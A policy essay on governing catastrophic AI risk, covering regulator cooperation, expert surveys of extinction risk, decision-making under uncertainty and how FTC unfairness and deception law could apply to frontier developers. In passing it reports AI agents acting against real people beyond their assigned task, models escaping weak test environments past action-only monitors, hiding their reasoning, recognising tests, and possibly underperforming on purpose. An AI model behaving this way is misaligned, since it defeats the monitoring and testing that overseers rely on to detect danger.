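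A government could also abuse concentrated power. The Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company insisted on safeguards against using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On August 27, 2026, a federal judge found that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to Faegre Drinker. Officials who could hold back any model on secret national security grounds would have a much more effective way to punish a critic. The courts might correct them again, but judges struggle to review a decision when they see only part of the evidence. National Security Agency staff are well suited to testing a model's hacking ability, but Warner's bill would still need strong safeguards against this kind of abuse.

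### Referral and joint working

Legislators can avoid some of these problems by giving one body the lead on technical questions and letting several others keep enforcement powers. A safety body's testers might discover that a model readily helps with weapons, even though its developer has told customers that safeguards prevent this. They could refer the case to the FTC, which could demand the company's internal test results and use the testers as expert witnesses. Likewise, if FTC lawyers investigating a privacy complaint found emails about a leaking test environment, they could alert the safety body, whose staff could judge how serious the leak was.

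Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes a British version: a central AI body, set up by statute, that would convene existing regulators, check that they have enough resources and fill the gaps between them. The body could lead the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which the CMA already works with the regulators for data protection, communications and finance.

Limited budgets are one reason for regulators to share AI experts. In 2024 the British government offered £10 million to improve its regulators' AI skills. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, cites a parliamentary committee's calculation that an equal split among the 14 regulators then preparing AI plans would give each about £700,000, or 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover. That would pay for a handful of specialists at each regulator for perhaps a year, and they would probably duplicate one another's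 work. A single technical centre could lend staff to whichever regulator had a case.

Confidentiality complicates referral. The FTC can share confidential material with some enforcement agencies, but CAISI is not one of them, so the FTC might need the company's consent or a formal arrangement making CAISI's experts part of its investigation. Developers who show a safety body their unreleased models also expect discretion. If the British institute gave the CMA a test result that exposed a company's false claim and led to a large fine, other companies might stop volunteering their models, leaving the institute without early access to the next generation of systems.

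A legal right of access would largely remove this dilemma, because a developer could not retaliate by withdrawing. Without that right, a safety body could agree with developers in advance on which cases it would refer. It might keep quiet about ordinary flaws that a company fixed promptly, but report any company that knowingly released a dangerous model or lied to the public about the results. If a developer refused even those terms, the FTC or the CMA would have good reason to make its own inquiries.

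## How much evidence a regulator needs before acting on extinction risk

Officials who can demand a developer's records or order a model off the market have to decide when the evidence justifies doing so. They can't estimate the risk of human extinction from past cases because there are none, so they have to rely on researchers' opinions, scientific reviews and tests of current models.

### What researchers estimate

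The most widely quoted figures come from surveys that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The team received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is about three times the median because some respondents gave much higher figures. Other versions of the question had medians of 5% or 10%.

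Critics suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer after reading the questions. He objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective.

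*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers to name what worried them most about AI. Few named extinction, though AI Impacts reports that the response rate was only 4%. The two surveys are also compatible, since a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and worry more about something that is already happening.

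Forecasters disagree even after long discussion. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people trained in forecasting methods, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

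The form of the question can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X".

AI models agree with one another much more closely than people do. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the 2023 question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are weak evidence about the risk, because the models learned from much of the same human writing and may be repeating a figure from it.

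Some recent surveys cover what to do about the danger instead of how likely it is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Both results reflect respondents' values as well as their forecasts, so an official can't convert them into a probability.

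### What current models can do

Scientific reviewers have more evidence when they assess what AI can do today. More than 100 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, wrote the second International AI Safety Report, published on February 3, 2026. They made no policy recommendations, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes. They concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

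Regulators can treat that list as warning signs, some of which have since appeared. The breach of Hugging Face in July showed that models could get into real systems without being told to. In August the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond the task its staff had set. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools an attacker has. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the institute stopped its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and that by October 1 it could resume most of those tests.

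The institute also has evidence about evasion of oversight. In May 2026, its paper *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that people's ability to oversee AI could decline. The institute's researchers then tracked this in tests of new models before release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

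Developers often monitor an agent by having a second model read its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. When researchers told recent models to escape weak simulated test environments, the models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

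These results don't show that any model would try to escape unprompted, since the researchers told the models to try. But if monitors miss more bad behaviour, a year without a reported incident is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Safety tests are weaker evidence too, because models can now recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes.

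### The case against using the probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore numerical estimates of extinction risk when they make policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. Forecasters cannot extrapolate from similar events, because no past event resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Nobody has an equally reliable theory for AI, where the outcome also depends on inventions and politics.

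That leaves a forecaster's personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a record doesn't help with very rare events. In it, two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, but this would hardly affect her score because so few of her forecasts concern such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

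Averaging many forecasts won't remove a bias that the forecasters share. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect there is one, because people often go into AI research believing AI will change the world, and people who fear extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on democratic grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, which a guess does not provide. Officials could not, for example, justify banning the open release of powerful models by citing a guessed probability of extinction. Precise figures can also confuse officials. While she chaired the FTC, Lina Khan estimated the danger at 15% and called herself a techno-optimist, a label Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

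Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Bommasani expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that people and organisations will set. They want governments to put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

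Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, the first step in many accounts of how people might lose control, but they want to measure it. In the first tests, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers that frontier agents had written. The researchers see a growing gap between open-ended work and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has improved rapidly. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, so a regulator could treat a change in the results as an early warning.

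### Replies to the sceptics

Grace agrees that the survey answers are rough guesses, but she argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing, because an official who leaves AI alone is acting as if the danger were small. She would rather use the stated guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, also defends probabilities, because they let people see who has been right about AI progress. This is a good reason to ask forecasters about next year's models, but it does not answer the thought experiment about very rare events.

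Narayanan and Kapoor have written that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their 2024 essay replied that uncertainty is a problem for both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor could know that restrictions would probably increase it. They answer a related objection by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That rule is reasonable for bans, but it is a much weaker argument against a request for test results.

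The incidents of 2026 might also supply some of the missing data. If every company reported its small escapes, regulators could use them as astronomers use small asteroid impacts. But nobody knows how the frequency of small escapes relates to the chance of a very large one. The number of deaths from AI so far is an even worse guide. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this count would probably suggest a tiny chance of extinction, because it reflects present technology and people are worried about future technology.

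The sceptics therefore have a good case against treating 5% as a measurement, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that it does. They want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

### When the estimate is wrong by a factor of 100

Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an AI catastrophe that would kill 10 million people. The expected toll is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths, or 1,000 deaths a year. In most years nobody would die, and the figure is an average over a very long time.

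Suppose a safety rule would cost $200 million a year and reduce that chance by a tenth. Officials can compare the rule's benefits with its costs by valuing each prevented death at $10 million, a round figure somewhat below what US agencies typically use. The table shows how the comparison changes if the chance is 100 times lower or higher.

| Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year | Deaths the rule prevents | Value of those lives | Result |
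|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 | $10 million | Costs are 20 times the benefits |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | $1 billion | Benefits are 5 times the costs |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | $100 billion | Benefits are 500 times the costs |

The same rule is a waste of money in the first row but clearly worth its cost in the last. A hundredfold error is realistic, since in the 2022 tournament an AI expert at the 75th percentile gave an estimate at least 100 times that of a superforecaster at the 25th.

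Averaging the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If officials considered all three equally likely, the average would be about 1 in 300, and 99% of it would come from the highest figure, 1 in 100. Their decision would depend almost entirely on whether they had been right to include that figure. Bates similarly warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when estimates span several orders of magnitude.

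Waiting ten years for more data would also do little to help officials tell a serious danger from a slight one. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 100 a year, there would be a 90% chance of getting through the decade without one. If it were 1 in 10,000 a year, that chance would be 99.9%.

Extinction makes the calculation harder still. With 8 billion people at risk, even a one-in-a-million yearly chance means 8,000 expected deaths a year. If officials also count everyone who might have been born later, the loss becomes so large that almost any probability justifies almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. Officials would also have to guess how much a rule reduces the danger, since nobody has measured this for any AI rule. A rule might even increase the danger,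 for example by moving development to less careful companies.

### What regulators do without a reliable number

Regulators often set a limit on the risk they will tolerate instead of calculating the best trade-off. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees workplace safety, treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death as about the most an industry should impose on a member of the public. It regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

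A 5% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the British limit. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit but about 50 times the level that the Executive calls broadly acceptable. Under this approach, both groups' estimates would justify further safety work, even though they differ by roughly a factor of ten. The comparison is rough because the estimates are still unreliable and the limits were designed for risks that engineers can calculate. Still, officials can sometimes decide what to do without knowing which forecast is right.

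Precaution is a more general approach. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Extinction would be irreversible. But precautions can also cause harm. Germany closed its nuclear power stations partly from fear of an accident, and economists have estimated that pollution from the fossil fuels it burned instead killed hundreds of people a year, or more. A long halt to AI could likewise delay medical discoveries.

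Engineers and toxicologists add safety margins to allow for what they don't know. To set a limit for a chemical in food, regulators often take the highest dose that did no visible harm to animals and divide it by 100, partly because people may be more sensitive than animals. An AI regulator could add a similar margin by requiring that a model be unable to help design a pathogen even after expert testers remove its safeguards and give it extra tools. This works for abilities that testers can measure, but it would be much less useful against a model that performed badly on purpose.

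Regulators can also start with steps that take few resources and are easy to reverse. The UK institute stopped its riskiest tests after one incident, without first estimating the odds of a disaster, and resumed most of them within about two months. If the danger had not been real, the institute would have lost only some time.

Gathering information is often the cheapest step. In the first row of the table, the safety rule would waste $190 million a year. A $5 million study of developers' safeguards would pay for itself if it had even a 3% chance of preventing one year of that waste, and it would be worth far more if it revealed a danger like the one in the last row. The study could show whether companies' containment and monitoring worked, though it could not establish the probability of extinction.

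### How much evidence each step requires

How much evidence officials need before acting depends on the size of the danger, how much harm the action itself could do, and how easily they can reverse it. Asking a company for its incident logs does little harm even if the fears are groundless. Banning a technology could harm the public a great deal, so officials need much stronger evidence before doing so.

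| Step | Evidence that is enough | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A plausible route to disaster that many informed people take seriously | Met |
| Demand information | Signs of the danger in real systems, and company records that could change officials' assessment | Met |
| Restrict a model or practice | Repeatable tests or incidents showing that a particular system is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate | Met for some poorly contained tests, but not for frontier AI in general |
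| Ban a type of AI | Strong evidence that no available safeguard is adequate and that the ban would reduce the danger | Disputed, and not met by surveys or current tests |

Surveys alone justify monitoring, because they show that many researchers take the danger seriously. The incidents and the monitoring results justify demanding information from companies, because the companies hold the logs, warnings and test results that outsiders need. Whether a court would accept the same evidence as proof of "likely" injury is a separate legal question.

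Regulators should restrict only what their evidence is about. If independent testers found that a model could repeatedly escape a secure test environment, officials could reasonably hold back that model until its developer fixed the problem and the testers confirmed the repair. They would not need to estimate the chance of extinction. The same finding would be a poor reason to restrict a much weaker model from another company.

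People disagree most about a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence. Axios reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without better alignment methods. If he is right, the evidence needed for a ban might come too late.

Governments can reduce this problem by preparing to act before they know whether they will need to. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Legislators could also agree in advance on what would trigger a temporary halt, such as AI agents both producing original AI research without human help and committing sabotage in tests that monitors failed to catch.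 Officials would then only have to establish whether those things had happened.

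## Whether consumer law reaches a catastrophe that has not happened

To act against the developer of a frontier model, the FTC has to show that the developer broke the law; evidence that the model is dangerous is not enough by itself. In consumer cases, Section 5 offers two ways to show a violation. The agency can argue that the company acted unfairly, which normally means proving that people were harmed or were likely to be. It can also argue that the company deceived people, which doesn't require proving any danger.

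### Where the unfairness test comes from

From 1964 the FTC asked whether a practice injured people, whether it offended public policy, and whether it was immoral or unscrupulous. In 1978 it used these criteria to propose a ban on all advertising aimed at children. Congress refused to fund the agency, which shut down for several days (Judge Tjoflat, 2018, *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*).

In December 1980, the FTC's commissioners wrote to two senators that consumer injury would be their main test of unfairness and that immorality would no longer be a separate ground. Lawyers call this letter the Unfairness Statement. Congress wrote the test into the FTC Act in 1994, at 15 U.S.C. 45(n). A practice is now unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh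 it.

FTC lawyers would have to prove every part of the statutory test in court. It would not help them to argue, as some people believe, that building a machine that might kill everyone is plainly immoral.

### Whether a rare disaster is "likely"

In the 1980 letter, the FTC said it was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms", but it accepted in a footnote that an injury could be substantial enough if it raised "a significant risk of concrete harm". The risk of another break-in by a model under test is much more concrete than the risk of human extinction, which looks speculative by this standard because nobody can say when or how AI would cause it.

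The leading case on rare dangers concerns International Harvester's petrol tractors, which had the fuel tank in front of the driver. Heat from the engine raised the pressure in the tank, and if the driver loosened the cap while the tractor was hot, fuel could erupt over him and catch fire. The company had made about 1.3 million of these tractors since 1939. The FTC (1984) knew of twelve such accidents that caused injuries, which killed one person and burned eleven. That is fewer than one per 100,000 tractors in more than 40 years. The company's engineers commonly took the caps off during tests.

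The commissioners still found that International Harvester had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers properly, because the injuries were terrible and a warning was cheap by comparison. The company's eventual warning programme cost about $2.8 million, or roughly $230,000 for each known accident. The commissioners issued no order because the company had already given an adequate warning and stopped making petrol tractors.

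The case offers only limited support for action on AI. By 1984, the commissioners could rely on injuries that had already happened, including a death, and on decades of accident records. In a footnote, they wrote that without such experience they would judge a risk from the best indirect evidence available, which for AI might include test results and near misses. But they also warned that usable liability rules could not be based on a danger without some measure of its probability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make much the same objection to forecasts of extinction.

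The FTC went further in its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In 2005 the laboratory's billing manager installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music, and set it to share her documents folder. The folder later held a file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and test codes of about 9,300 patients. Tiversa, a security company, found the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, Tiversa reported the laboratory to the FTC. The agency had no evidence that an identity thief had downloaded the file or that any patient had lost money.

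An administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the case in 2015. He read "likely" to mean highly probable, and he thought the agency's lawyers had shown only that harm was possible. The commissioners reversed him in July 2016. They held that a "significant risk" was enough, and that a practice could be unfair even if injury was unlikely, provided the possible injury was large (FTC, 2016). They also held that the agency should judge the risk as it stood when the company acted. On that reasoning, a developer that ran a reckless test could not defend itself by pointing out that nothing had gone wrong.

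On this reading, the FTC would weigh probability and severity together, much as officials multiply the chance of a disaster by the deaths it would cause. Extinction is about as severe as an injury can be, so even a small chance of it might count. But the commissioners did not need to rely on a small chance of harm to decide against LabMD. They found a high likelihood of harm, because millions of people used the file-sharing network and many could easily have found the file.

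Their precedents also gave them less support than they suggested. Besides the tractor case, they relied on a 1973 case against Philip Morris, which had given away razor blades in a way that could let small children get hold of them. No child had been hurt. But the 1980 letter shows that Philip Morris had settled, so no court had tested the FTC's theory.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016), three Eleventh Circuit appeals judges granted LabMD's request to suspend the order during its appeal. They did not read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood", and they thought the FTC's interpretation was probably unreasonable. This view was preliminary and does not bind later courts. When the same court decided the appeal in June 2018, it assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had acted unfairly and struck down the order because it was too vague. The court therefore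 never finally decided whether a grave but improbable injury is "likely".

Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, had been more sympathetic to the FTC in *F.T.C. v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (2015). As Judge Ambro recounted, hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and ran up more than $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The judges accepted that conduct can be unfair before anyone is injured. They also held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else causes it more directly. This would help the FTC in a misuse case, because a developer could not escape liability simply by blaming the terrorist who used its model. But Wyndham's customers had suffered real losses, so the judges did not have to decide how unlikely an injury could be and still make conduct unfair.

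The FTC sued D-Link, which made internet routers and home cameras, over security flaws that hackers could exploit. In 2017 a federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the agency had identified no losses, only a possibility of injury. He let several claims about D-Link's advertising go ahead, even though they concerned some of the same flaws.

The table applies three readings of "likely" to two dangers from AI. The first is extinction or permanent disempowerment, which had a median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The second is another break-in by a model being tested at a company that has not fixed its containment.

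| Reading of "likely" | Who adopted it | 5% chance of extinction | Another break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly probable | FTC's administrative judge, 2015 | No | Perhaps |
| Not a low likelihood | Eleventh Circuit, 2016, as a preliminary view | No | Probably |
| A significant risk, weighed with severity | FTC commissioners, 2016 | Arguably | Yes |

Causation is a problem even on the most generous reading. The researchers estimated the danger from all future AI, whereas the FTC has to connect an injury to one company's practice. If their 5% estimate were spread evenly over 50 major models, each would account for about 0.1%, and no one knows how to divide it more accurately. FTC lawyers would do better to leave extinction out of the complaint and prove that a particular practice was likely to cause a smaller injury.

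### Whether the injury is substantial, and to whom

Death and serious illness count as substantial injuries. In the LabMD decision, the FTC repeated its long-standing view that a small harm to many people or a large harm to a few can be substantial. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help would easily meet this part of the test.

It is less clear that losing control of society would count as an injury. The 1980 letter treats harm to money, health and safety as the normal kinds of injury and largely excludes emotional and subjective harm. If a small group used obedient AI to take over a government, the loss might be permanent, but it would be mainly political, and consumer lawyers would struggle to describe it as an injury the FTC Act was meant to prevent.

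The commissioners also said in 1980 that they might hold back if another agency had the main responsibility for a health or safety matter. They had already rejected a petition for a rule requiring fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans. Scientists suspected that some of these gases, called fluorocarbons, were damaging the ozone layer. The FTC left the subject to scientific and legislative bodies with more suitable expertise or jurisdiction. This is a fairly close precedent for leaving a global danger to specialists. But no federal agency has compulsory powers over catastrophic risk from AI, so the FTC has less reason to defer than it had with aerosols.

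The injured people also don't have to be the company's own customers. LabMD mostly dealt with doctors' offices, and many patients may not have known that it held their records. The children who might have found the Philip Morris razor blades hadn't bought anything. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court upheld a case against a website that let users create and send cheques but did little to check their identity. Fraudsters used it to draw money from the accounts of people who had never visited the site. On that reasoning, if an escaped AI agent stole someone's bank details, that person could be an injured consumer without ever having used AI.

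These victims still had some connection with ordinary commerce, as patients, householders or bank customers. A person who caught an engineered virus would be a victim of a crime or a disaster, and the developer could argue that calling him a consumer stretches the word too far. In the tractor decision, the commissioners said they did not ordinarily seek "specific social outcomes" and wanted consumers to make their own decisions. The FTC could answer that everyone is a consumer because everyone buys things. That argument is logically sound, but a court might reject it because it would make every public danger a matter for the FTC.

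### Avoiding the injury and weighing the benefits

Nobody can reasonably avoid a catastrophe that affects the whole world, so this part of the test would usually favour the FTC, even if AI companies had warned the public. When International Harvester argued that farmers could have avoided their injuries by leaving the fuel cap alone, the commissioners replied that the farmers did not know how bad the consequences could be. An AI company's chief executive who warns that the technology might kill everyone has told people about the consequences, but the warning does not help them avoid the harm, because people who refuse to use AI would die in the same disaster as its customers.

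The benefits are harder for the FTC to deal with. The 1980 letter requires the agency to count a remedy's effects on innovation and investment as well as its cost to the company. If FTC lawyers described the practice as "developing frontier AI", they would have to show that its dangers outweigh new medicines, cheaper software and the other benefits people hope for. To weigh those dangers, they would also need a probability of disaster, and no reliable one exists.

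They would have a much better case if they described the practice more narrowly. Suppose a company kept running hacking tests for a month after its staff had warned that the test environment leaked. The only benefit of carrying on would be the month saved. The UK AI Security Institute paused most of its riskiest tests for about two months, which suggests that a company can stop for repairs without losing much. The FTC has said that it won't put an exact price on a life, and that in close cases about physical safety it will give consumers the benefit of the doubt.

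The current leadership may not want to bring even this case before someone is hurt. Mufarrige (2025), in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, said the agency should use Section 5 only where a company undermines consumers' choices or where empirical evidence satisfies the balancing test. Andrew Ferguson read the law similarly when he opposed the Rytr order, arguing, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts, that unfairness requires proof of substantial and unavoidable injury. FTC staff took a broader view in 2023, when they advised companies to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before releasing AI products, according to the National Law Review's *The Federal Trade Commission and Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would not enforce that advice, because it is not law.

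### Writing an order that a court will enforce

The FTC can prove that a company acted unfairly and still lose because its order is too vague to enforce. It ordered LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Judge Tjoflat imagined the agency later accusing the company of disobeying. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme includes a certain measure, and LabMD's expert would disagree. The judge could not tell from the order which expert was right. If the judge sided with the FTC, the agency could come back and demand another measure, and the court would gradually end up managing the business.

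The court therefore insisted that an order specify the acts it forbids, especially because a company that broke one could then face a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation or each day. An order forbidding a developer to connect models to the internet during hacking tests without a named person's approval would have a much better chance than one requiring it to "maintain reasonable AI safety," which would almost certainly fail.

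Orders covering AI safety are difficult to write because safety methods change quickly. A precise order might require a form of monitoring that newer models have learned to evade, while a flexible one might be too vague to enforce. The FTC could reduce the problem by writing short, specific orders and asking to revise them, but it would need technical staff to keep up.

Tjoflat also wrote that an unfair practice must offend a clear and well-established policy, which the FTC has to find in the Constitution, a statute or the common law. This goes beyond the 1980 letter, in which the commissioners said that consumer injury could be enough by itself. The FTC could probably meet the requirement in an AI case. Tjoflat thought the LabMD case rested on negligence law, and a case about careless containment could too. The agency could also cite state safety laws as evidence of a policy, though the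 commissioners cautioned in 1980 against relying on a policy that only one state has adopted. From January 2027, California, New York and Illinois will all have such laws.

The Eleventh Circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but a company may challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business. A large AI developer does business in every circuit, so it could choose the Eleventh, which has been the most sceptical of the agency.

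### Why deception is easier to prove

The FTC (1983) set out its approach to deception in a letter to Congressman John Dingell and applied that approach in the tractor case a year later. The agency must show that a company's claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who interpret it reasonably. The misleading point must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

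To prove deception, FTC lawyers don't have to show that anyone was injured or that the company meant to mislead. The commissioners presume that a company's express claims are material, because it would be unlikely to make claims that didn't influence customers. They presume the same of implied claims about a product's safety. The agency also doesn't have to weigh harm against benefits, because it sees no benefit in deception.

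This lets the FTC bring cases about safety without deciding how dangerous AI is. A developer might advertise that independent experts had tested its model when they had not, or say that a breach exposed no customer data when its own logs showed that it had. The agency could prove either case mainly from documents.

However, saying nothing about a danger is usually not deception. The FTC cleared International Harvester of deception even though it had failed to warn farmers properly. The commissioners reasoned that a company that sells a product implies it is reasonably fit to use and free of gross safety hazards, but doesn't promise that nothing could ever go wrong. A developer that never mentions extinction therefore probably deceives nobody. A half-truth can be deceptive, though. If a company announced that its model had passed nine safety tests but left out that it had failed a tenth, on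 biological weapons, the FTC would have a strong case.

The agency's case also depends on where the company makes the claim. Claims in advertisements or on product pages are the simplest to challenge. Claims in a safety framework are less certain, because a developer could say it wrote the document for regulators and researchers and ordinary customers never read it. The FTC has dealt with similar arguments about privacy policies, which few people read either, and has treated false promises in them as deceptive since the late 1990s. The comparison with privacy policies is closer if a company refers to its framework when it sells its products.

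Voluntary commitments to the government, such as the White House Accord, are further from ordinary advertising. The companies made them to the President, and a commitment to "work towards" better controls may be too vague to break. The FTC would have a better claim if a company falsely told customers that it was complying with the Accord. Mufarrige has said that consumer protection includes making sure sellers keep their promises, so the FTC's current leadership accepts the general principle.

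Some statements fall outside consumer law because they are not really claims about a product. A court might treat a chief executive's essay arguing that AI would be safe as political opinion, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to mislead anyone.

### A company that skips a promised test

Suppose a developer sells an AI model by subscription. Its website says, "Before we release any model, outside experts test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon." In September a rival is about to launch a better product, and the outside experts are not free until November. The developer releases its new model without the test and leaves the promise on its website. Nobody misuses the model. When the experts test it, they find it harmless.

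The FTC could still win. Its lawyers would use a saved copy of the web page to prove that the company made the claim, and compare the release date with the experts' contract to prove it false. A reasonable customer who read the page in September would think the experts had already tested the model. The claim was express and concerned safety, so the agency could presume that it mattered to customers.

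Each new customer after the release saw a statement that was already untrue. The developer might reply that it meant to keep its promise when it made it, but that would be a good answer only if the FTC were complaining about what the page said before September. Showing that the model was harmless would not help the developer either, because customers paid for a model that experts had tested and did not get one.

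The FTC's case depends on what the company promised and when. If the website had said only that the company "aims to" arrange outside tests, the case would be weaker, because a company can sincerely aim to do something and fail. If the company had deleted the promise a week before the release, new customers would not have seen it, and the agency would have to rely on subscribers who had joined earlier. If the company had never promised a test at all, the FTC would have to argue that the release was unfair. That would require proving a likely injury, and the experts' finding would hurt its case.

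Winning the original case would not necessarily make the next model safer. The commissioners could order the developer to stop making false claims about its tests, but it could comply either by testing its models or by withdrawing its promise to test them. Strict enforcement might therefore lead companies to promise less. California law limits this problem by requiring large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and forbidding them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

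### Models and organisations beyond the FTC's reach

A company that uses a model only internally has no customers to deceive about it. The FTC could still act if the company made false public claims about how it controlled the model, or if the model escaped and injured people. Section 5 covers conduct "in or affecting" commerce, which is broad enough to include most work on a future product. But the agency would have trouble learning of a problem in time, because customers cannot complain about a model they have never heard of.

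Non-profits are largely outside the FTC's authority, because the FTC Act covers corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. In the current investigation, the FTC can demand documents from METR, a non-profit, but might not be able to sue it. The FTC can sue Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI does business, because both are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a social purpose. The Act also exempts banks, airlines and common carriers, such as telephone companies, according to the U.S. Code's *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission*.

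The law applies to companies that release open-weight models, including free ones, but an order that binds the developer cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded. If a user removed the safeguards and then caused harm, the developer would say the user was responsible. The FTC might cite Wyndham and reply that the developer should have foreseen this.

The law covers foreign developers if their conduct is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States. A 2006 amendment made this clear, but according to the U.S. Code, it expires on September 30, 2027 unless Congress renews it. Even with the amendment, the FTC would struggle to enforce an order against a company with no staff or property in the country. It might have to persuade American cloud providers or app stores to cooperate, or leave the matter to other parts of the government.

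### First offences and slow rules

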